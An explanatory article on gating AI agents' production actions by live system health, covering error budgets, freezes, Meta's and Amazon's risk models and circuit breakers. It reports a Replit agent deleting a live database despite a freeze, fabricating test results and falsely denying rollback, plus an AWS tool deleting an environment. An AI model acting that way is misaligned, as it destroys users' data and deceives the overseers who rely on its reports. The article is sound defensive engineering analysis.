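# Gating autonomous agent actions on live signals of system health

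## What does it mean to make an agent's freedom to act depend on system health?

A health gate is a rule that allows, restricts or blocks an action based on live readings of whether a computer system is working. Software engineers have long applied such rules to their own work, for example by holding back new releases while a service is failing. The same rules can limit AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built around a language model, that take actions through tools rather than only answering questions. With the right tools, an agent can merge code, deploy it, edit configuration or repair an outage in production, the running system that users depend on. A health gate gives the agent more freedom to act when production is healthy than when it is failing.

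### What agents do in production

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, describes how the company uses AI in site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large services running. One of its agents, the AI Operator, responds first when an alarm goes off. It runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a probable cause and picks a remedy. It carries out the remedy itself for minor incidents, but a human engineer must accept it first for critical operations. The agent then waits for a set period to see whether the alarm clears, and investigates again if it does not. Other tools let Google's agents search logs, inspect running jobs, shift traffic between sites and change how much computing capacity a service has.

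Some products give agents less freedom. In June 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, launched an agent that can trace an incident to the deployment that caused it and recommend a fix. The agent has read-only access by default, and a person has to approve the fix.

Agents also change production indirectly, by writing code that later goes live. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests in a month. But a pull request is a proposal to merge a change, and reviewers reject some of them. A lot of the code on GitHub also never runs in production.

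Vercel reported that agents accounted for more than half of deployments on its platform in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier. The software blogger paddo points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026) that this count includes previews, which are temporary copies of a site for checking a change before release. The figure is therefore better evidence of who starts a change than of what reaches users.

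### How a system's health becomes visible

Engineers judge the health of a large service from telemetry, the data that the system emits about its own behaviour, because they cannot observe its health directly. Metrics are measurements taken over time, such as requests per second or the share of requests that fail. Logs record single events, and traces follow one request through the programs that handle it. An alert is an automatic notice that a reading has crossed a threshold.

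A test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one, usually before the code goes live, so a pass is direct evidence about the code but only indirect evidence about the running service. An incident is a service disruption that people or agents are working to end. Someone or something has to declare it, so an open incident is partly a judgement. Teams may also track an error budget, the amount of failure that their reliability target permits over a period.

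Any of these becomes a health signal when someone uses it as live evidence of whether the system is working. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that a monitoring system can easily misclassify a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic as a failure.

### Permission as a function of state

Ordinary access rights depend on two things, who is acting and what they want to do:

permission = f(actor, action)

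An administrator gives a role to an engineer or an agent, the role carries a list of permitted actions, and the answer stays the same until somebody edits the list. A health gate adds a third input:

permission = g(actor, action, state)

Here "state" means the current readings from the system. The gate g can allow an action, refuse it, or restrict it, for instance by requiring a human's approval or limiting how many machines the action may touch. A fixed permission is the special case in which g returns the same result for every state. In practice an organisation would use both functions, so that an action goes ahead only if the actor has the right to take it and the current state allows it.

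One of Google's examples shows why the third input matters. Draining a cell means removing a group of servers from the load balancer, which spreads users' requests over the available machines, so that traffic goes elsewhere. It is a common first response when those servers malfunction. Papapanagiotou and colleagues observe that draining a cell might be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak.

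Suppose, for example, that a service has five cells, each able to handle 1,000 requests per second. On a quiet day, 2,500 requests arrive each second. If an agent drains one cell, the other four carry 625 each and no user notices. At peak, 4,500 arrive. Five cells can carry that at 900 each, but four would have to carry 1,125 each, so draining one faulty cell would overload all the healthy ones. The agent, its credentials and its command are the same in both cases, so f must return the same answer. A gate with access to the traffic reading can use that reading to allow the drain only when total traffic is below what the remaining cells can handle, here 4,000 requests per second.

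The service at peak was working before the drain, but it had little spare capacity. "Health" here therefore has to cover spare capacity and other circumstances as well as outright faults. Google's risk check accounts for ongoing deployments, active incidents, the state of the error budget and the time of day.

An enforcement point is a component outside the agent that applies the gate before an action takes effect. In Google's design, an agent cannot drain a cell directly. It has to send a request to a separate control system, which uses deterministic checks to verify the available capacity and limits how quickly such actions can follow one another, whether the caller is an agent or a human. If there is too little capacity, the control system blocks the drain even when the agent misjudges how much is left. Google's own account of the design does not report how many harmful actions the checks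 have stopped.

### Fixed permissions, approvals and conduct monitoring

Fixed permissions suit actions that would do harm in any state, such as deleting the only copy of a database. They work badly for actions like draining a cell, because whoever writes the permissions has to pick one answer for all conditions. If an organisation forbids its agent to drain cells, the agent cannot help with many outages, but if it permits draining, the agent can also do it at peak.

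Requiring a human's approval every time is more flexible, because the approver can look at a dashboard before deciding. But nothing forces the approver to look, and each request takes attention. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that reviewing code line by line, at four to ten times today's volume, would lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping. Approving operational actions would probably lead to the same problem. A health gate can limit approval requests to times when the readings are bad, which is one way to vary an agent's autonomy level, meaning how much it may do without approval.

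Monitoring the agent's conduct is easier to confuse with a health gate, since both use live readings. A conduct monitor tracks the agent's commands, logged reasoning and rate of actions, while a health gate tracks the system the agent acts on. If an agent drains a cell at peak because a human told it to, a conduct monitor would detect nothing unusual, because only the timing is wrong. Health checks would not catch an agent copying customer records out of a healthy service. Google uses both kinds of control, and its conduct monitoring includes logs of its agents' reasoning and automatic cut-offs for agents stuck in a loop.

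### The Replit freeze

A deployment freeze is a period in which an organisation forbids or restricts changes to production. It is about the simplest state a gate can use, since it is either on or off. In July 2025 a freeze failed, and the failure became a standard warning about agents.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a browser-based platform for building software. The agent deleted a live database despite what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and it also made up test results and data. The agent then told him, falsely, that restoring the database to an earlier state would not work, but Lemkin recovered the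 data himself.

Most of this comes from Lemkin's posts on social media. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called it unacceptable. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, and many news reports repeated this. That explanation is less trustworthy, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback and may also have been wrong about why it acted as it did.

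The freeze existed only as words in the agent's instructions. A language model produces its next action from all the text it is given, and an instruction in that text makes some actions less likely without making any of them impossible. The agent still had working credentials for the production database, and nothing between the agent and the database checked for a freeze. If an enforcement point there had applied the freeze, the deletion command would have returned an error, whatever the agent had read or concluded.

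Masad's remedies mostly restricted the agent regardless of system health. Replit introduced an automatic separation between development and production databases, a fixed permission that prevents an agent doing development work from ever reaching live data. This suits the case better than a health gate would, because deleting Lemkin's data would have been wrong whatever state the system was in. A "planning-only" mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without touching the live code, is closer to an enforced freeze, because the user decides when it applies, regardless of system health.

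The fabricated test results are a separate problem because test results are health signals, and a gate that accepted these from the agent would have opened on false evidence.

### The Cost Explorer outage and Amazon's response

The second well-known case is disputed. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer went down in one region in mainland China. Customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use this service to examine their spending.

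Rosner-Uddin (2026), in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, cited four people familiar with the matter who said the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays more of the newspaper's reporting, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. The newspaper also described a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI tools, and quoted a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

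Amazon rejects this account. In a February 2026 statement, it attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, with one service affected in one of 39 regions and no customer inquiries. The company told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

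The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon's review of the outage is internal, so outsiders cannot determine which account of the cause is right. In both accounts, overly broad access rights let a destructive change through, and neither mentions any check on the state of the service. Such a check might not have helped, because deleting a customer-facing environment does damage even when the service is healthy. Narrower access rights look like a more direct fix. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which is a form of human approval.

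A further dispute followed in March 2026, over Amazon's shopping site, which had gone down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements were false. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none had involved AI-written code. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports from internal documents obtained by CNBC that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the retail site.

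Whether or not Amazon adopted the sign-off rule, the rule as reported ignores system state. It depends only on the actor (the engineer's seniority) and the action (whether AI helped with the change). A junior engineer with an AI-assisted fix would need the same signature during an outage as on a quiet morning, and a senior engineer's AI-assisted change would get no extra check even while customers could not pay. The "controlled friction" Roytburg describes depends on which part of the site a change touches, so it would not vary with system health either. A health gate would have tightened restrictions on the same deployments as the outages mounted and loosened them once the site recovered.

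## Which rules stop change when a system is unwell, and do they work?

Three older rules in software engineering vary with conditions, unlike the sign-off rule reported at Amazon. One blocks further merges while the build is broken. A deployment freeze blocks changes on certain dates or during an incident, and an error budget policy blocks them once too much failure has accumulated. Teams wrote these rules for human engineers, but they can apply equally to an agent that merges or deploys code.

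All three restrict changes because changes cause many failures. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template Google published, attributes roughly 70% of the company's outages to changes.

### A broken build blocks merges

Most teams keep one main copy of their code, and an automatic pipeline builds and tests it after each merge. If the build or the tests fail, the build is "broken", and engineers are supposed to fix it before merging anything else.

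GitLab's *Engineering Workflow* puts repairing a broken build ahead of other development work. The default repair is to revert the change that caused the failure, and the revert needs only one maintainer's approval. Engineers whose merges fail only because of the known breakage should wait, since another merge could add new failures and make the original one harder to trace.

The only exceptions are changes that relieve an ongoing production incident or repair the build. Even then, the latest test run must be less than two hours old, and an open incident must already list every failure from that run. This keeps an urgent fix from introducing a new test failure unnoticed.

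The rule also affects production. According to GitLab's *Deployments*, the company's release software prepares a new version every hour on weekdays from the latest commit that passed its tests, so no newer code goes out while the tests are failing.

The rule depends on the tests, which may miss a fault or fail when the code is fine. It can also be slow, because GitLab opens an incident only after the same failure has blocked several pipelines, which can take a few hours. Meanwhile, every open merge request has to build on the broken code, so one breakage holds up more work when agents are opening many merge requests. GitLab's handbook describes the procedure but gives no figures on how many outages it prevents.

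### Freezes during incidents and on fixed dates

GitLab grades incidents from severity 1, the worst, to severity 4. When someone declares a severity 1 or 2 incident, GitLab's tools block deployments to the main production servers by default. Downgrading the incident to severity 3 or 4 lifts the block, unless someone has set it by hand. Release managers can override the block after consulting the engineer on call.

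The freeze is partial. New versions still go to the canary, a part of production that serves a few projects and a small share of users, so engineers can keep checking new code. Database migrations, which change how the system stores data, also continue if they are part of a canary deployment. An agent whose code has already merged could therefore affect some users and the shared database during a serious incident.

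GitLab also freezes changes by date, using the soft and hard "change locks" described in its *Change Management*. A soft lock covers weekends and monthly release days, and blocks riskier infrastructure changes while letting most code deployments continue. A hard lock covers the week of Thanksgiving and the period from December 20 to January 5. It blocks all deployments, infrastructure changes and feature switches, except for changes needed to resolve a severity 1 or 2 incident. These exceptions need approval from both the engineer on call and the incident manager.

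A date doesn't show whether the servers are working. GitLab uses hard locks mainly when few staff are available, because a failure would take longer to repair. Low staffing is also a reason to restrict agents over a holiday, when fewer people are around to notice a mistake.

GitLab enforces its locks in the deployment pipeline, whereas the Replit freeze relied on an instruction to the agent making the change. GitLab's *Production Change Lock* describes how Runway, the company's internal deployment platform, checks the date and halts any deployment that falls within a lock. A service's owners can skip the check by setting a variable, although company policy does not count this as an official exemption. An agent with permission to edit the same settings could presumably skip it too.

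### Error budget policies

A service level objective (SLO) is a target for reliability over a period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. That target leaves an error budget of 0.1%, so a service that receives a million requests in the period can fail 1,000 of them and still meet its SLO.

Thurgood sets out a policy for a fictional mobile game. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its service level objective (SLO). The only exceptions are fixes for security issues and for "P0" issues, the highest-priority bugs.

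The halt applies whatever caused the failures. The cause only affects what the engineers work on in the meantime. If their own bug used up the budget, they must work on reliability, but if a company-wide network fault did, they may carry on building features. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written review, even if the service is still within its SLO. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

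Engineers often convert the budget into minutes of full outage. For a 99.9% SLO over 30 days:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes

0.1% × 43,200 minutes = 43.2 minutes

With steady traffic, a fault that affects half of all requests uses the budget half as fast as a full outage, so it could last 86.4 minutes before the budget runs out.

The burn rate measures how fast a service is using its budget:

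burn rate = actual error rate ÷ error rate that the SLO allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alerting an engineer immediately when the burn rate is above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. For a 99.9% SLO, that means 1.44% of requests are failing. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so one hour at this rate uses:

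14.4 × 1 ÷ 720 = 0.02, or 2% of the budget

If the errors continued at that rate, the budget would run out in 50 hours. The one-hour reading shows that the loss is large enough to matter, and the five-minute reading shows that it is still happening.

After a long outage, a gate that uses the burn rate can reopen weeks before one that uses the remaining budget, because the burn rate measures current failures while the budget also counts recent ones. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Microsoft's business email service had a 24-hour outage in November 2026, which an executive described as "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". If a service with a 99.9% SLO went down completely for that long, its five-minute burn rate would return to normal within minutes of the repair, and a gate based on that reading would reopen. Under Google's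 example policy, which uses the remaining budget, releases would stay frozen for about four weeks, until nearly all of the outage had dropped out of the window.

Budgets also work poorly for services with few users. In Google's example, a service that receives 10 requests an hour and has a 99.9% SLO can fail only seven requests in 30 days, and each failure uses 13.9% of the budget. A few random errors could stop all releases. Google's suggestions include generating artificial traffic, monitoring several related services together and lowering the SLO.

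### What more changes do to the same budget

Suppose that 2% of changes fail and that each failure costs the equivalent of two minutes of full outage. The monthly cost is then:

number of changes × 2% × 2 minutes

| Changes per day | Failed changes in 30 days | Outage minutes | Share of 43.2-minute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 28% |
| 36 | 21.6 | 43.2 | 100% |
| 50 | 30 | 60 | 139% |

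At ten changes a day, the team has most of its budget left for other problems. At fifty, failed changes use two minutes a day and exhaust the budget on day 22. If agents raise the number of changes from ten to fifty a day, the team will start to run out of budget every month, even though each change is as safe as before.

With an unchanged budget, the team can average at most 36 changes a day. To make 50, it would have to cut the failure rate from 2% to 1.44%, or recover from each failure in about 86 seconds instead of two minutes. It could also loosen the SLO, but users would then get a less reliable service.

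The real limit is lower, because other things fail too. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) works through scenarios for a 99.9% service that loses half its error budget to background errors. With that loss added, the budget in the example would run out on day 16 instead of day 22.

The calculation also assumes that agents' changes fail as often as people's, which nobody has established. paddo cites a June 2026 survey by New Relic, a monitoring company, in which 94% of 200 engineering leaders rated AI-generated code better than human code at review, but 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. Faros AI, which analyses data from developers' tools, found that changes merged without review had risen by 31.3%. As paddo points out, neither dataset links a reviewed change to its later failure. More incidents could simply reflect more changes, as in the table.

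### Meta's risk-based freezes

Error budgets and ordinary freezes treat nearly all changes alike, although most changes are harmless. Meta has tried to hold back only the riskiest ones.

Meta used to block every change during certain high-risk periods. Engineers objected because this also stopped changes that could not affect users, such as those to internal tools. Meta then asked experts to list the riskiest parts of the code and held back any change that touched them. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on past data. The experts' list would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of outages. A statistical model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%.

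Meta's model produces a Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely a proposed code change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause an outage. Meta investigates every outage and records which change triggered it, if any, so the model can learn from confirmed cases. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose training data covered about 855,000 changes, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused outages. The researchers rebalanced the data to five harmless changes for every harmful one, so that the model would not learn to call everything safe. They then tested the model on about 181,000 later changes.

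The researchers compared several kinds of model. One was a logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a change and turns the total into a probability that the change is harmful. The facts include whether the same file was involved in an earlier outage, how many files the change touches and how many changes its author has made before. Another was a language model already trained on Meta's code and past changes. They trained it further to output 1 for a harmful change and 0 for a harmless one, and used the probability of a 1 as the risk score.

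Meta decides what share of changes to hold back in each period, and its tools block those with the highest scores. The affected engineer can wait until the freeze ends, revise the change to lower its score or request an exception. On past data, the models caught the following shares of outages:

| Changes held back | Random selection | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
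| 5% (weekends) | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% (medium impact on users) | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% (high impact on users) | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model is clearly better than chance, but most of the changes it holds back would have done no harm. At the 10% level, it would have held back about 18,100 changes to catch 129 of 305 outages, or roughly 140 changes for each outage caught.

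The score describes the change rather than the health of the running system, and Meta sets its threshold by the calendar. A health gate could use the same kind of score but set the threshold from live readings, so that an agent's low-risk changes would still go through when the error budget was running low.

### What happened in winter 2023

Meta first ran a major production test of the approach over three days of record traffic in July 2023, using a simpler model that scored files rather than whole changes. According to Mockus and colleagues, it held back 26% of changes at first, about 17% had to wait until the period was over, and there were no major outages.

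In the largest trial, which ran from mid-November 2023 into January, Meta scored whole changes with a logistic regression and held back 16% of them. Engineers landed 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, while outages fell by 52% and the cost of dealing with them fell by 47%. Outages per landed change therefore fell by about two-thirds.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing only two winters. Traffic, staffing, testing or other reliability work may also have changed between them, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the model's. If the winter of 2022 was unusually bad, the next one would probably have looked better anyway. The paper gives the drop in outages as a percentage without the number of outages, so it is hard to judge how much of the drop could be chance.

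The figures compare a selective freeze with the older kind used the previous winter. They suggest that Meta could let many more changes through without causing more outages. They can't show how many outages either freeze prevented, because both winters had one.

Some outages may also have moved to a later date. Mockus and colleagues explain that the main purpose of weekend freezes is to delay outages until weekdays, when engineers are available. A count that stops when the freeze ends would miss any failures caused by the delayed changes. A better test would randomly assign comparable teams to different freeze rules and count outages for several weeks afterwards. Meta has run live experiments on a related tool, a system that recommends reviewers for the riskiest changes (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*).

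Meta has since expanded its use of the score, which now comes from a fine-tuned version of its Llama language model. In August 2025, Meta said the score had helped it eliminate major code freezes. During one sensitive period in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. Meta described the production impact as minimal but did not give the number of outages.

The Diff Risk Score covers only code, although configuration changes also cause a large share of Meta's outages. Meta is developing separate models for these. Until such models work well, an agent that edits configuration could cause an outage without its change receiving a reliable score. The published results come from changes made in 2022 and 2023, before agents wrote much code. An author's past experience may relate to risk differently when the author is an agent that has submitted thousands of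 changes.

### Amazon's deployment risk model

Amazon's Prime Video freezes deployments during big live sports broadcasts, which blocks every change even though only about 5% of changes lead to incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh et al., 2026) describes a model that could replace these blanket freezes.

The model uses 28 features of the change itself, such as code complexity and style violations, and, unlike Meta's regression, no information about the author. A language model extracts many of these features, and a conventional machine-learning classifier estimates the risk from them. The researchers argue that the features apply equally to AI-generated code. That would be useful for gating agents, whose track records may be short or misleading.

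The team tested the model on 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. It caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. A language model asked to judge the changes directly did much worse, with at best about 16% of its warnings correct. Meta got good results from a language model only after training it on past outages, so a general-purpose agent's opinion of its own change is probably a poor substitute for a purpose-built score.

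Amazon's figures are not directly comparable with Meta's, though they look far better. Harmful changes made up 5% of Amazon's data and about 0.2% of Meta's. If Amazon's model made errors at the same rates on Meta's test data, fewer than 30% of its warnings would be correct, because there would be many more harmless changes to flag by mistake. Amazon's team also mixed older and newer changes when splitting its data for training and testing, while a model in real use has to predict the outcomes of new changes from older ones.

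Amazon had not yet tried the model during a live event. The team planned to run it in the background first, without acting on its predictions. The intended system would flag risky changes for a person to review rather than block them itself.

### The case against freezes

*The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk by two Netflix employees, argues that blanket freezes prevent one kind of failure but create others. Changes pile up and reach production all at once when the freeze ends. During the freeze, bugs go unfixed, security patches wait, and some changes become too old to roll back.

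The pile-up matters more when agents are writing code, because they can keep working through a freeze. In the earlier example, the team used up its budget on day 22. If agents and people continued to prepare fifty changes a day, about 420 would be waiting at the end of the month. Roughly eight of them would fail, which would use 17 minutes, or 39%, of the new month's budget. The faults would also be harder to find in a large batch. GitLab warns that a single package may contain several hundred changes and that rolling it back removes them all.

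Teams can reduce this problem by releasing the backlog gradually or by freezing fewer changes. Meta's risk scores let low-risk changes continue, and GitLab's incident freeze lets new code reach the canary. A team could also limit how much work its agents prepare during a freeze.

Rules that stop change usually exempt urgent fixes. Google's example policy exempts security fixes and the highest-priority bugs, and GitLab lets engineers make changes to resolve serious incidents. However, in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports warnings from former security officials and others that pressure to fix software flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Urgent fixes should therefore still be tested, even when they are exempt.

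Exemptions also give teams a way around the freeze. In GitLab's *Create new label for blocking deployments and feature-flags*, a staff member says that when a serious incident had no bearing on deployments, staff either asked the engineer on call to approve each deployment, which had become laborious, or deliberately downgraded the incident. Downgrading an incident removes the block but also makes the system look healthier than it is. GitLab's current procedure lets staff change the deployment block without changing the severity, so they have less reason to downgrade incidents.

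At Meta in winter 2023, engineers landed more than a third of the held-back changes after giving a reason. Many of these exceptions may have been justified, since most high-scoring changes are harmless. But writing a reason for an exception takes a person some effort and makes them accountable for it, whereas an agent can produce a plausible reason for every change in seconds. If agents are subject to a freeze, someone else should decide whether to grant them exceptions.

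### Should people and agents share an error budget?

Google's example policy gives each service one budget, no matter who makes the changes, which could be unfair to human engineers. Suppose agents make forty of the fifty daily changes in the example and people make the other ten. The agents' changes would use the budget at a rate of 48 minutes a month and the people's changes at only 12, but both groups would have to stop on day 22.

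The team could instead give agents 28.8 of the 43.2 minutes and people the other 14.4. Agents would use up their share at the end of day 18 and stop, while people could continue all month. Total downtime from changes would be 40.8 minutes, which is within the SLO.

A full split has problems, though. It is often unclear who was responsible for a failure, for example when an agent writes a change and a person approves it. Amazon and the Financial Times' sources still disagree about whether the Cost Explorer outage was the fault of an engineer or an AI tool. Mockus and colleagues note that several changes can jointly trigger one outage. Smaller budgets are also more sensitive to bad luck, so one 15-minute outage would exhaust the people's share. Engineers might also submit agents' work under their own names once the agents' share had run out.

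Users don't care who caused a failure, so it makes sense to keep one overall error budget that stops nearly all changes when it runs out. A team could also set a lower limit within that budget for failures caused by agents' changes, and require human approval for further agent changes once those failures reach it. Mistakes in assigning blame would then affect only whether agents need approval, and the overall budget would still protect users.

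## How does a circuit breaker cut off an activity and restore it?

A circuit breaker automatically stops an activity when failures pass a threshold, and later tests whether the activity can resume. It works within seconds, whereas a freeze under an error budget policy can last for weeks. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised the idea in his book *Release It!* as a way to keep one failing service from bringing down the programs that depend on it.

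Nygard's account, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Circuit Breaker*, starts with household wiring. When homes first had electricity, people plugged in too many appliances, and the wires sometimes got hot enough to catch fire. An electrical breaker cuts the current before that happens. In software, when a service stops answering, the programs that call it keep waiting, and each waiting call ties up memory and connections until those programs fail too.

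### Closed, open and half-open

Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, explains the design with a short program. The breaker sits between a program and the service it calls, and has three states:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. A call fails if it takes longer than 0.01 seconds, and any success sets the count back to zero. After five failures in a row, the breaker opens.
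- Open: every call gets an immediate error, and none reaches the service.
- Half-open: once 0.1 seconds have passed since the last failure, the breaker lets a call through as a trial, or probe. If the probe succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

The terms "open" and "closed" come from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit. An open breaker therefore blocks activity, unlike an open gate.

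Counting failures in a row misses a service that fails every other call, because each success resets the count. Fowler suggests that a breaker could instead trip at a failure rate, such as 50%. It could also use different thresholds for different errors, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections. Some errors are a normal part of a program's work and should not count. Fowler also recommends letting operations staff trip or reset the breaker by hand.

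### One trip and recovery

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends an automatic cutoff for every external service that AI agents depend on. Its example settings are an error rate of 50% within 60 seconds, five consecutive timeouts, and a probe every 30 seconds, but the right thresholds depend on how reliable each service normally is.

Suppose that a group of agents searches a log database 40 times a minute, and the database starts to fail under heavy load:

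| Time | Result | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 2 of the last 40 searches failed (5%) | Closed |
| 12:01:00 | 14 of the last 40 failed (35%) | Closed |
| 12:01:20 | 20 of the last 40 failed (50%) | Opens |
| 12:01:50 | First probe times out | Stays open |
| 12:02:20 | Second probe times out | Stays open |
| 12:02:50 | Third probe succeeds | Closes |

The agents can't search for 90 seconds. In that time they would have sent about 60 searches, but the database receives only three, which gives it a chance to recover.

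The timeout rule is faster than the error-rate rule when a service stops completely. If the agents send a search every 1.5 seconds and each one times out after five seconds, the fifth timeout comes 11 seconds into the outage. The error rate would take about 33 seconds to reach 50%, because the 60-second window would still contain many earlier successes.

AWS also recommends recording each breaker's state as "healthy", "degraded" or "open" in a store that every agent can read. Without a shared record, 100 agents with separate breakers could each make five failed calls before stopping, for a total of 500.

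### Why resuming should be harder than stopping

In the example, a single successful probe closed the breaker, but one success is weak evidence of recovery. If the database were still failing 60% of searches, a probe would have a 40% chance of succeeding. The chance of three successes in a row would be only 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) if the results were independent. In the version Microsoft describes, the breaker closes only after a set number of consecutive successes, and one failure in the half-open state reopens it.

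Engineers use the term hysteresis for a stricter condition for resuming than for stopping. Without it, a breaker can "flap", or switch back and forth, when readings hover around the threshold. The same problem affects a health gate. Suppose that one gate blocks agents' deployments whenever at least 5% of users' requests are failing. Another gate starts blocking at the same point, but allows deployments again only after two consecutive readings of 1% or less:

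| Minute | Requests failing | Single threshold | With hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | 6% | Block | Block |
| 3 | 4% | Allow | Block |
| 4 | 6% | Block | Block |
| 5 | 4% | Allow | Block |
| 6 | 5% | Block | Block |
| 7 | 3% | Allow | Block |
| 8 | 1% | Allow | Block |
| 9 | 0.8% | Allow | Allow |

The single-threshold gate switches six times, and in minutes 3 and 5 it lets agents deploy to a service that is still unhealthy. The other gate switches only twice, but it can block for too long. If the error rate settled at 2%, agents could not deploy again unless a person stepped in.

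Hysteresis also doesn't help if the activity itself causes the failures. If the log database can handle only 30 searches a minute, it will answer every probe, then fail again as soon as the agents resume sending 40. The breaker would need to restore traffic gradually and stop increasing it when errors return.

### When only part of a service fails

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, raises a more basic objection in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022). Large systems can often lose one part and still serve most users, but a breaker can turn this partial failure into a complete one.

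Brooker's example is a database that keeps users' records on three groups of servers, for names starting with A–H, I–R and S–Z. If many users called Aaron arrive at once, the A–H servers may fail while the others work normally. If the A–H servers get 60% of all calls and fail every one, a breaker with a 50% threshold would trip and also cut off users such as Jane and Tracy, whose servers are still working. If they get only 40% of calls, the error rate stays below the threshold and callers keep overloading the A–H servers.

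A separate breaker for each group of servers would solve this, but Brooker notes that callers usually don't know how a service divides its data, and mostly shouldn't. A record that all agents share could make the problem worse, since failures on one group could stop agents whose own calls were succeeding.

### Protecting production from an agent's changes

A circuit breaker that counts failed calls protects the service the agent is calling. It does much less to protect production from the agent's changes, because the call that makes a harmful change often succeeds. If an agent deploys faulty code, for example, the deployment tool may report success, which resets the failure count to zero. To protect production, a breaker has to monitor the running service's error rate and block further changes when it rises.

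Even then, the reading may come too late. *Release It!, 2nd Edition* (Nygard, 2018) describes an outage at Reddit, the discussion site. During a migration, Reddit's configuration system restarted the autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers. The autoscaler read an incomplete configuration and selected nearly every server for shutdown.

After the outage, Reddit added a "governor", a limit on how fast automation can act. DevPath's *Governor*, a course lesson on the outage, explains that the autoscaler can now shut down only a certain percentage of servers at a time. If Reddit had 1,000 servers and a limit of 50 every ten minutes, for example, 850 would still be running after half an hour, giving staff time to step in.

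A governor should slow only actions in the unsafe direction, such as shutting down servers or deleting data. Which direction is unsafe can depend on the amount, because adding servers helps users but eventually costs too much. The limit can therefore be loose within a normal range and tighter outside it.

Google similarly limits how quickly agents' actions can follow one another. A governor depends on what the automation has recently done, so it works even when health readings are late. An organisation could also tie the governor's limit to those readings, for example by cutting it from 50 servers to 10 when errors rise.

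Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, gives each agent its own breaker, which cuts off the agent when it exhausts an error budget or reaches a cost limit. The error budget covers the agent's own performance, such as the share of tasks it completes correctly. An agent with a good record could therefore keep making changes while production was failing for an unrelated reason.

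### Agents that retry or find another route

Brooker argues that retries mostly make matters worse in large systems, because overload causes calls to fail and each retry adds to the load. Retries can also multiply when an agent and its tool both retry. If the agent uses the tool four times and the tool makes up to four attempts each time, the service could receive 16 calls for one piece of information.

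A shared breaker stops these calls once it opens. But if each agent process keeps its own failure count, restarting the agent or starting a helper resets the count to zero. Agents that keep retrying may also send a burst of calls as soon as the breaker closes.

Repeated errors can also trip a breaker unnecessarily. Authensor, a vendor of a rate limiter for agents, gives an anecdote about an agent that tried to install the same software package 47 times in under three seconds because it couldn't detect a network error. If a shared breaker counted such failures, one agent's loop could cut off a working service for all the other agents.

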